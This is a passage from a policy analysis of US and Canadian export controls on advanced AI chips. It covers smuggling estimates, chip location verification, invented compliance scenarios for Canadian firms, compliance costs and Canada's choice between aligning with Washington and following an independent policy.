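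The listing came 17 months after the site inspection, although BIS needs only reasonable cause to list a company. Megaspeed had known about the inquiry since June 2025, so a wish to avoid alerting the company is a weak explanation for the delay. A trade truce with China could also explain it. BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025, and Reuters reported in June 2026 that it had held off listing other Chinese companies, including the AI developer DeepSeek.

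The delay became a political problem when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia reinstated him on the day of the listing, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly criticised the Commerce Department for not acting sooner.

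House Democrats want to know whether Nvidia influenced the investigation. Denar.mk's *Нови проблеми Nvidia* reports that in August 2025 Nvidia asked Commerce officials for a meeting with one of the investigators and told them that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had approved direct contact. Nvidia says it talks to officials to provide information and get guidance, and BIS says it follows the rules in all its investigations. A supplier has good reasons to talk to investigators about a customer, so the contact alone does not show that Nvidia slowed the case.

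### Canada's enforcement record

Canadian export prosecutions have often involved sanctions on Iran. In 2010 an Ontario court convicted Mahmoud Yadegari of trying to send Iran pressure sensors that could have been used in uranium enrichment. In 2014 an Alberta company, Lee Specialties, paid a $90,000 fine for a shipment of rubber seals to Iran. Neither case involved chips, and it is unclear whether Canada has ever prosecuted anyone over advanced AI chips.

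The United States has also prosecuted Canadian residents over simpler electronics. Nikolay Goltsev and Kristina Puzyreva of Montreal pleaded guilty in New York in 2024 over a scheme that sent more than $7 million of electronic components to Russia. Goltsev received 40 months in prison and Puzyreva 24.

Permit refusals give little more evidence, since the few in 2025 were all for munitions and none involved commercial electronics.

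For AI chips, the most likely explanation is that Canadian officials have had little law to enforce. Many AI chip exports need no Canadian permit because the export control list has no entry for AI chips, so there is often no offence to prosecute. The department also expects very few permit applications even if it adds the entry.

Low detection probably matters as well. In the alleged Toronto shipments, controlled goods passed through Canada under false descriptions, and customs officers cannot inspect technology sent by e-mail or through the cloud. According to Gowling WLG's *Export Compliance For Canadian Aerospace & Defence* (2026), a company can breach the federal guidance on cloud storage without any evidence that someone abroad read the files, so a breach may leave no trace outside the company's own systems.

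Canadian officials may also prefer to detain a shipment or talk to the exporter, which costs less than a trial and rarely becomes public. This could explain the lack of public cases for listed goods such as chip-making equipment. It is a less convincing explanation for AI chips, because the CBSA also needs a legal ground to detain them. If Canada adopts the new entry and still brings no cases after a few years, low detection will become a more plausible explanation.

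### How many chips reach China illegally

In a June 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. Their median estimate was 140,000. The range is wide because they had to extrapolate from reported cases and other public evidence.

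The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia processors reached China in three months of 2025. At $40,000 to $60,000 per chip, that is roughly 17,000 to 25,000 chips, or 67,000 to 100,000 a year at the same rate. That annual rate is within the range for 2024.

The US prosecutions suggest a rough minimum for the number of chips smuggled. Prosecutors say that Lui bought 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. At that price, with eight chips per server, the $300 million in his case would buy about 8,500 chips and the $510 million in the Super Micro case about 14,500. Adding the roughly 7,000 chips that Hsu ordered and the few hundred in the Tampa case brings the total to about 30,000. This is probably too high for those cases, because B200 servers cost more and agents stopped some of the shipments.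 Even so, the total covers more than two years of conduct and is only about a fifth of the median estimate for 2024 alone, which means that either most smuggling goes unpunished or the median is too high.

Nvidia argues that smuggled chips are of little use because data centres are complex and the company does not support or repair restricted products. Lennart Heim, an independent analyst, told The Wire China that smuggling is unlikely to supply the huge clusters needed for the most advanced models, but could serve research institutes or military users who run simulations.

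Smaller quantities can still matter for AI. If all of Hsu's 7,000 chips had reached one buyer, their combined Total Processing Performance (TPP) would have been about 111 million, more than three times that of the cluster DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

Legal sales could reduce the demand for smuggling, but only for chips that the United States licenses and China allows in. In early 2026, BIS approved the sale of more H200s and MI325Xs than Grunewald and Fist's highest estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2024, but few had arrived by July. Smugglers also still have a market for newer Blackwell chips, which remain barred from export to China.

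Paying informants might uncover more cases. The Houston investigators relied on a tip, and Grunewald supports a bipartisan bill that would give people who report export violations a share of the resulting fine.

### Verifying a chip's location

US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a companion bill followed in the House. The Senate bill would require controlled AI chips to have a way of verifying their location before export, starting 180 days after it became law. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted to an unauthorized location. The bill's progress by December 2026 is unclear. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location verification.

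The usual proposal does not rely on GPS, which works poorly indoors and is easy to deceive. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round trip sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance in kilometres = round-trip time in milliseconds × 100

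If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 3 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. A reply over fibre from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster.

A slow reply is harder to interpret, because a busy network can delay the reply from a chip that is in its approved location. The method therefore works best for confirming that a chip is where it should be, and a chip that fails repeatedly needs an inspection. The method might have helped in the Super Micro case, because the non-working dummies could not have signed replies, and thousands of missing replies would have given inspectors a reason to look further.

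Nvidia mainly objects to mandatory controls built into hardware. It argues that a hidden way to disable or track chips would give hackers a target and damage trust in American technology. The objection is strongest against a remote off switch, which some proposals include. Location checks don't have to disable a chip, and in 2025 Nvidia developed software that lets data-centre operators see where their chips are. Because that software is optional, it does little to stop an owner who wants to hide chips.

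Foreign customers may dislike American proposals to track the location of advanced chips. In July 2025 Chinese regulators cited these proposals when they summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in its H20 chip. Buyers in friendly countries might have similar doubts about giving a US agency or manufacturer a list of their chips' locations.

Location checks have technical limits too. An attacker who extracted a chip's secret key could answer the checks from an approved site while the chip ran elsewhere. Owners could keep smuggled chips offline, and those already in China may never receive the necessary software. The checks also can't identify a remote user, so a chip in Malaysia would pass even if a company in Shenzhen was renting it.

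## Firms that fall under both countries' rules

A company in Canada that handles American chip technology must comply with both countries' export controls, and a Canadian permit and a US licence cannot substitute for each other. In practice the stricter rule governs, but which country is stricter depends on the goods and the buyer. For example, the United States is stricter about exports to a data centre in Malaysia, while Canada requires permits for many listed goods going to close allies.

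The following four cases use invented companies and the rules as of early December 2026. They assume that Canada had not yet adopted its April 2026 proposal to list AI chips.

### Servers shipped from Ontario to Malaysia

Suppose an Ontario manufacturer buys Nvidia chips made in Taiwan, builds them into 50 servers with eight chips each, and sells the servers to a Malaysian cloud company.

Under Canadian law, the servers are of Canadian origin, so item 5400, the entry for US-origin goods, does not apply. Group 1 of the Export Control List (ECL) may still cover them as fast computers. The exporter adds up the processors' speed in trillions of 64-bit operations per second and multiplies the total by 0.3 or 0.9, depending on the type of processor. In recent editions of the common list, a computer is controlled if the result is above 70.

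An H100 performs up to 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so a server with eight performs up to 536 trillion. Even with the lower weighting of 0.3, the server scores about 161 and needs a permit. Nvidia's newer B300 is much faster at AI work, but Nvidia cut its 64-bit speed to little more than 1 trillion operations per second, so a server with eight B300s scores less than 10.

| Eight-chip server | Canadian permit now | Canadian permit under the April 2026 proposal | US licence for a Malaysian buyer |
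|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Required under Group 1 | Required | Required |
| B300 | Probably not required, unless another entry applies | Required | Required |

The current Canadian list can therefore cover an older AI server and miss a newer, more powerful one. The proposal would fix this by measuring Total Processing Performance (TPP) instead.

Both servers remain subject to the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) after the manufacturer builds the chips into them. The shipment is a re-export and has needed a licence since 19 November 2026. The manufacturer can apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) itself or through an American agent. It must also ask whether the buyer will rent the chips to Chinese companies. The 400 H100s have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 6.3 million, so this order alone cannot exceed the 12 million limit, but a second order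 of the same size could take the data centre over it.

Canada would probably grant a permit for the H100 servers, since it denied no Group 1 applications in 2025. The US decision is harder to predict because BIS reviews these applications case by case, and the requirement was only weeks old in early December.

If the buyer were the Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company, a report to BIS would replace the US licence for the destination, but the manufacturer would still need the Canadian permit.

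Celestica, a Toronto company that builds servers and network equipment for large cloud companies, lists export controls among the business risks in its annual reports. It also has plants in Malaysia and Thailand. If it assembled a server in Malaysia for a customer there, Canadian permit rules would not apply because the server would not be exported from Canada. US law would treat the delivery as a transfer within Malaysia and require a licence. Celestica's main customers are American, so many of its sales should qualify for the exclusion. It might be able to bring chips into its plants under a manufacturing exception, which National Law Review lists among the few still available for these countries.

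### A Canadian data centre with a Chinese-owned customer

In the second case, a data centre near Montreal has 2,000 H100s and rents 600 of them to the Toronto subsidiary of a Shenzhen company. Section 744.24 of the EAR requires a licence once such customers can use more than 12 million TPP. The 600 chips provide:

600 × 15,832 = 9,499,200

That leaves 2,500,800. The customer now wants to add Nvidia B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each:

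2,500,800 ÷ 36,000 = 69.5

The data centre can add 69 B200s without a licence, but not 70. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so the practical limit is eight servers:

| What the customer rents | Total TPP | Above the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 600 H100s | 9,499,200 | No |
| 600 H100s and 8 B200 servers | 11,803,200 | No |
| 600 H100s and 9 B200 servers | 12,091,200 | Yes |

An operator this close to the limit would need the manufacturer's exact figure for the B200. It would also have to decide whether to count its other Chinese-owned customers. Counting them is the safer reading of the rule.

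If the ninth server is new and the supplier knows how the data centre will use it, the supplier needs a licence to deliver it. If the operator instead reassigns a server already in the building from a Canadian customer, the operator has to apply. BIS would decide case by case. The older rule on shipments "for an entity", under which BIS generally presumes denial, should not apply because the customer receiving the ninth server has less than half of the total computing power.

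The operator also has to determine which customers count as Chinese. Jones Day describes the limit as covering customers owned or controlled by individuals in China, which is broader than the headquarters test. On that reading, a Toronto start-up whose main shareholder lives in Shanghai could count toward the limit.

Canada does not require a permit to rent out the chips, but the customer may need one to send its own files abroad. If the Toronto subsidiary used the data centre to design a chip with gate-all-around transistors and sent the controlled parts of the design to Shenzhen, it would be transferring technology out of Canada. According to Gowling WLG, Global Affairs Canada generally expects the user of a cloud service, not the provider, to apply for a permit.

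The result can differ if the customer is abroad. McCarthy Tétrault reports that, under the department's guidance, no transfer occurs when a foreign company keeps its own encrypted technology on a Canadian server, opens it only from outside Canada, and gives nobody in Canada access. This partly answers whether foreign customers can download their own files without a permit.

### A Toronto chip made in Taiwan

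A Toronto company might design an AI processor and hire TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, to make it. Under the US foundry rule of January 2025, TSMC can rely on the company's own classification of the chip if the company is an "approved" or "authorised" designer.

The Toronto company counts as authorised in December 2026 if its headquarters are in Taiwan or a country in group A:1 or A:5, and neither it nor its ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. Canada is in both A:1 and A:5.

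The company's status will soon also depend on an application. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for designers to apply for approval from 13 April to 31 December 2026. After that, applicants may count as authorised for 180 days, which would end on 29 June 2027 if the period starts on 31 December. If the Bureau has not decided by then, the company could be neither approved nor authorised.

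If the company misses the deadline, the result depends on what it designs:

- **A car chip with 10 billion transistors.** TSMC can still package the chip, confirm the transistor count and treat it as an ordinary product, because BIS kept this option for Canadian designers in November 2026.
- **An AI processor above the US threshold.** The chip is controlled whatever its transistor count. Under the worldwide requirement that Holland & Knight describes, TSMC would need a licence even to send the finished chips to Toronto.

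If a Malaysian company bought the Toronto designer, TSMC could no longer rely on the transistor count for the car chip, because BIS considers where both the designer and its ultimate parent are based.

Canadian law applies when the company sends its design to Taiwan. Under the current list, the company would need a permit mainly if the design included gate-all-around technology. Under the April 2026 proposal, it would need one if the design were for a powerful enough AI processor. Officials would probably approve a transfer to TSMC, since Canada refuses few applications.

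Tenstorrent, which has moved its headquarters from Toronto to California, has designed a processor that falls between the two countries' limits. In 2024 it said its Blackhole chip, made by TSMC, could perform 745 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

745 × 8 = 5,960

The processor's score is well above the US threshold of 4,800 but 40 points below the proposed Canadian one. The new chip entry would therefore not require engineers in Toronto to get a permit to send the design to Taiwan, but the finished processor would be a controlled AI chip under US law.

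AMD's engineers in Markham, Ontario, work for an American company that BIS has already approved as a designer. Under the Canadian proposal, they would need a permit to send the design of a powerful data-centre chip directly to Taiwan, but not to colleagues in California.

### A foreign researcher in a Canadian laboratory

In the fourth case, a laboratory in Waterloo, Ontario, lawfully receives confidential instructions for making gate-all-around transistors from an American partner. The laboratory wants to share them with an employee who is a Chinese citizen.

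The US deemed export rule treats showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague as an export to the colleague's country, and it also applies abroad. If a Canadian laboratory releases US-controlled technology to an employee from a third country, the release is a deemed re-export, and the laboratory is responsible for getting any licence required. BIS determines the employee's country by their most recent citizenship or permanent residence, not their place of birth.

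Canadian export law applies only if the technology leaves the country, so the employee's location matters and nationality does not.

| Who gets access to the instructions | US law | Canadian export law |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian citizen born in China, in Waterloo | No deemed re-export to China | No transfer |
| Chinese citizen with Canadian permanent residence, in Waterloo | No deemed re-export to China | No transfer |
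| Chinese citizen on a Canadian work permit, in Waterloo | Deemed re-export to China; licence required unless an exemption applies | No transfer |
| Any of these employees, while visiting Shanghai | Re-export to China; licence normally required | Transfer; permit required |

Employers may not expect the result in the last row, because under the Canadian cloud guidance the employee does not have to open the file for the rule to apply. A laboratory can reduce the risk by blocking foreign logins or removing an employee's access before a trip. It also has to monitor its backups. McCarthy Tétrault gives the example of a cloud provider that stores an unencrypted recovery copy on foreign servers, where administrators can open it.

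BIS's licence requirement for AI chips does not extend to deemed exports, so the Chinese employee could work on many AI chip designs without a licence, but its controls on gate-all-around technology do cover new foreign employees. The brief licence requirement for two Anthropic models in June 2026 was much broader. According to Mondaq, it covered "all foreign persons", which would have included Canadians.

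The laboratory cannot simply exclude every Chinese citizen from the project. Ontario's Human Rights Code prohibits employment discrimination on grounds that include citizenship, place of origin and ethnic origin. The Canadian Human Rights Act, which covers federally regulated employers, prohibits discrimination based on national or ethnic origin. An employer can defend a restriction by showing that the job genuinely requires it and that accommodating the employee would cause undue hardship. It is unclear whether a foreign government's rule would satisfy this test. Ontario's code allows citizenship requirements imposed by law, but a tribunal might read "law" as meaning only Canadian law.

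Canadian companies have faced a conflict between the stricter US arms regulations and Canadian anti-discrimination law. In the late 2000s, Bell Helicopter settled a complaint in Quebec from a Canadian who had lost a training place because he was born in Haiti. The State Department later let some foreign employers screen staff for ties to certain countries instead of relying on nationality.

The EAR have a similar exemption. A foreign employer can share technology with a regular, permanent employee if the employer has authority to receive it, screens the employee for substantive contacts with D:5 countries, and takes other precautions. This reduces the conflict but does not remove it, because a Chinese citizen who often visits family or former colleagues in China is more likely to fail the screening than someone from France.

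The safest approach is probably for the laboratory to apply for a US licence for the researcher and offer them equivalent work in the meantime. The laboratory should ask everyone on the project the same questions and restrict only the controlled files. It may still lose the researcher if the licence decision takes months.

Canada's research security policy screens researchers by affiliation rather than citizenship. Since 2024, projects in sensitive fields such as AI and quantum science have been ineligible for federal grants if their researchers have ties to listed foreign institutions. Most of these institutions are in China, Iran and Russia, so the policy will affect some nationalities more than others.

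### The cost of complying twice

Canadian and US officials both expect exporters to spend about half an hour filling out an application, though most of the work comes before they start the form. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) estimates 29.7 minutes for the US form.

Firms that fall under both countries' rules have to classify their products under each country's control list. Entries based on the multilateral lists are similar in both countries, so an exporter can often use the same technical analysis for both. The newer national entries take more work because their tests differ. If a Canadian manufacturer changes the processor in a server, it has to check both lists again.

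In its April notice, BIS estimates that the later deadline will produce 20 more approved designers and 385 hours of paperwork, or roughly 19 hours for each designer seeking approval. That is manageable even for a small company, but the estimate probably leaves out the legal advice a company would want before explaining its ownership and customers to a foreign government.

Losing a sale because of licensing delays can cost an exporter more than the paperwork. Canada's standard for harder cases is 40 business days, or about eight weeks, and the US limit is 90 calendar days. An exporter that applied in Canada first, and in the United States only after getting an answer, could wait nearly five months for both decisions. Applying to both at once could save almost two months, but if either government refused, the exporter would have wasted its work on the other application. A customer that needs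 servers in six weeks may instead buy from an American company, which deals with only one licensing authority.

Ownership checks are another recurring cost, and the US 50 per cent rule, which BIS has suspended through 10 January 2027, would add to it. Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) warned that companies, including those outside the United States, would have to trace a foreign buyer's ownership up to its ultimate beneficial owners to comply with the rule. Private companies may refuse to disclose their owners, and public registers are often incomplete. Unless BIS extends the suspension, a Canadian exporter could lawfully ship a part to a customer without a licence in early January 2027 and need a licence to ship the same part to that customer a week later.

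Companies can shift some of these risks through contracts. Crowell & Moring advises them to update their contract terms and end-user certificates now. A Canadian exporter could benefit from terms that make delivery conditional on approval from both governments and require the buyer to report changes in ownership. The parties also have to agree in the contract on who pays for a delay or refusal. A small exporter may lack the bargaining power to get these terms from a large customer, while its American supplier insists on similar terms from the exporter. The exporter could then owe its customer compensation for failing to deliver goods it cannot legally ship.

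### Small firms and universities

These costs fall more heavily on small firms because much of the work does not grow with sales. A company needs someone who understands both control lists whether it exports two servers a year or 2,000. The Canadian government considered exempting small businesses from the proposed controls or giving them faster decisions. According to the Canada Gazette, the government found no practical way to do so because the controls exist for security reasons. It instead offers a telephone helpline and help from permit officers.

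The refusal to exempt small firms is reasonable because a two-person reseller can export a dangerous number of chips, and smugglers could easily set up small companies to exploit an exemption. Publishing more worked examples or giving faster classification advice would help small firms without creating that risk.

Applicants also have to trust both governments with confidential designs and customer names. Global Affairs Canada's *Statement by Minister of Foreign Affairs on cyber security breach* (2026) confirmed a breach in Canada's permit system. A small design company whose main asset is one unreleased chip has the most to lose from a breach like this.

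Universities can avoid many of the controls by doing open research, but the two countries define it differently. The US exemption for fundamental research depends mainly on whether the researchers intend to publish and are free to do so. The Canadian exemption for basic scientific research requires that the work aim mainly to acquire new knowledge rather than achieve a practical goal. A project to develop a better etching process for a chip factory could therefore qualify under US law if the results are meant for publication, but fail the Canadian test until the results become public.

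A contract can also remove the US exemption for fundamental research if it lets a company sponsoring the work veto publication for commercial reasons. The university then has to check whether its foreign students can see the results. It may turn down the money, or accept it and keep the project separate from its ordinary teaching laboratories.

Global Affairs Canada expects only a few universities and researchers to apply for permits under the April proposal. The forecast excludes projects that researchers redesign or abandon to avoid needing a permit. The department also contacts universities through the federal Safeguarding Science Initiative, which should help them recognise controlled work earlier.

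### Blocking orders and Chinese countermeasures

Canada's Foreign Extraterritorial Measures Act of 1985 lets the Attorney General forbid companies to comply with a foreign measure that harms significant Canadian trading interests or infringes Canadian sovereignty. A company that breaks such an order can be fined up to C$1.5 million.

The best-known order has barred Canadian companies since the 1990s from complying with the US embargo in their trade with Cuba. In 1997 Walmart's Canadian stores removed Cuban-made pyjamas from sale, then restocked them after the Canadian government began to investigate. A 2015 order opposed "Buy America" conditions for a ferry terminal in British Columbia.

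Canada does not appear to have used the Act against US chip controls, but the Cuban order could still affect a computer manufacturer. If a hospital in Havana ordered a Canadian-made server in which controlled US parts made up more than 10 per cent of the value, the manufacturer would need a US licence, but refusing the sale because of the embargo could break Canadian law. The manufacturer could apply to BIS and seek advice from Canadian officials, but it would face the same problem if BIS refused the licence.

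A similar blocking order covering chip sales to China is unlikely. Canadian officials share many of the US government's concerns about military use, and Canadian companies that obeyed the order would risk US penalties and the loss of American chips, which the Canadian government could not replace.

China has several ways to retaliate against firms that comply with US controls. Under rules issued in January 2021, its commerce ministry can prohibit compliance with a foreign law that it considers improper, and Chinese companies can sue a business whose compliance with that law harms them. The ministry also keeps an Unreliable Entity List, which it can use to bar foreign companies from trade and investment in China.

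In October 2025 China put TechInsights, an Ottawa company that takes chips apart, on its unreliable entity list. The listing barred people and companies in China from doing business with TechInsights or giving it information. China's Commerce Ministry accused the companies it listed that day of conduct such as military cooperation with Taiwan or helping foreign governments suppress Chinese companies. TechInsights had found TSMC silicon in a Huawei AI processor a year earlier, which may explain why China included it. It is unclear whether the later trade truce lifted the restrictions.

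Companies with staff or factories in China face the most risk when they refuse a Chinese customer's order because of US law. A Canadian exporter with no Chinese assets loses only the sale, but a manufacturer with a factory in China also has to consider its employees, its local contracts and the possibility of a lawsuit there. Such companies often cite commercial reasons for refusing, although this may not help if the customer can show that US law was the real cause.

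### Alignment with Washington and independent policy

Supporters of alignment argue mainly that it protects Canada's access to sensitive foreign technology. In the Canada Gazette, the government says that growth in the semiconductor industry depends on foreign partners being willing to trade such technology with Canada. Some companies and researchers feared limits on American exports, which could affect research collaboration as well as sales. Common definitions would also reduce the cost of classifying products twice.

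The opposing argument is based on sovereignty. Prime Minister Mark Carney said in Davos in January 2026 that great powers were using economic integration as a weapon, and that middle powers should build strategic autonomy together. His argument applies to chip controls, although he was not talking about them. Canada is spending C$2 billion on computing capacity under a "sovereign" AI strategy, but the US government can restrict who uses American chips in Canadian data centres.

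Canada has also suffered for helping to enforce US law. In December 2018 it arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, at the request of the United States, which accused her of fraud connected with sanctions on Iran. Days later, China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, and held them for nearly three years.

Aligning with US controls gives Canada little say over how Washington applies them. Even if Canada copied the entire US control list, BIS would still presume denial of a licence to ship H200s to China from Toronto, but not from California. However, Canada's exemption from the 2024 equipment rule suggests that strong domestic controls can bring a benefit.

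The April 2026 proposal falls between the two positions. It follows the EU and British threshold instead of the American one, and would let the Minister of Foreign Affairs decide separately on some of the most powerful chips. Canada could refuse a sale that the United States had approved, but could not override an American refusal as long as the chips depended on American technology.
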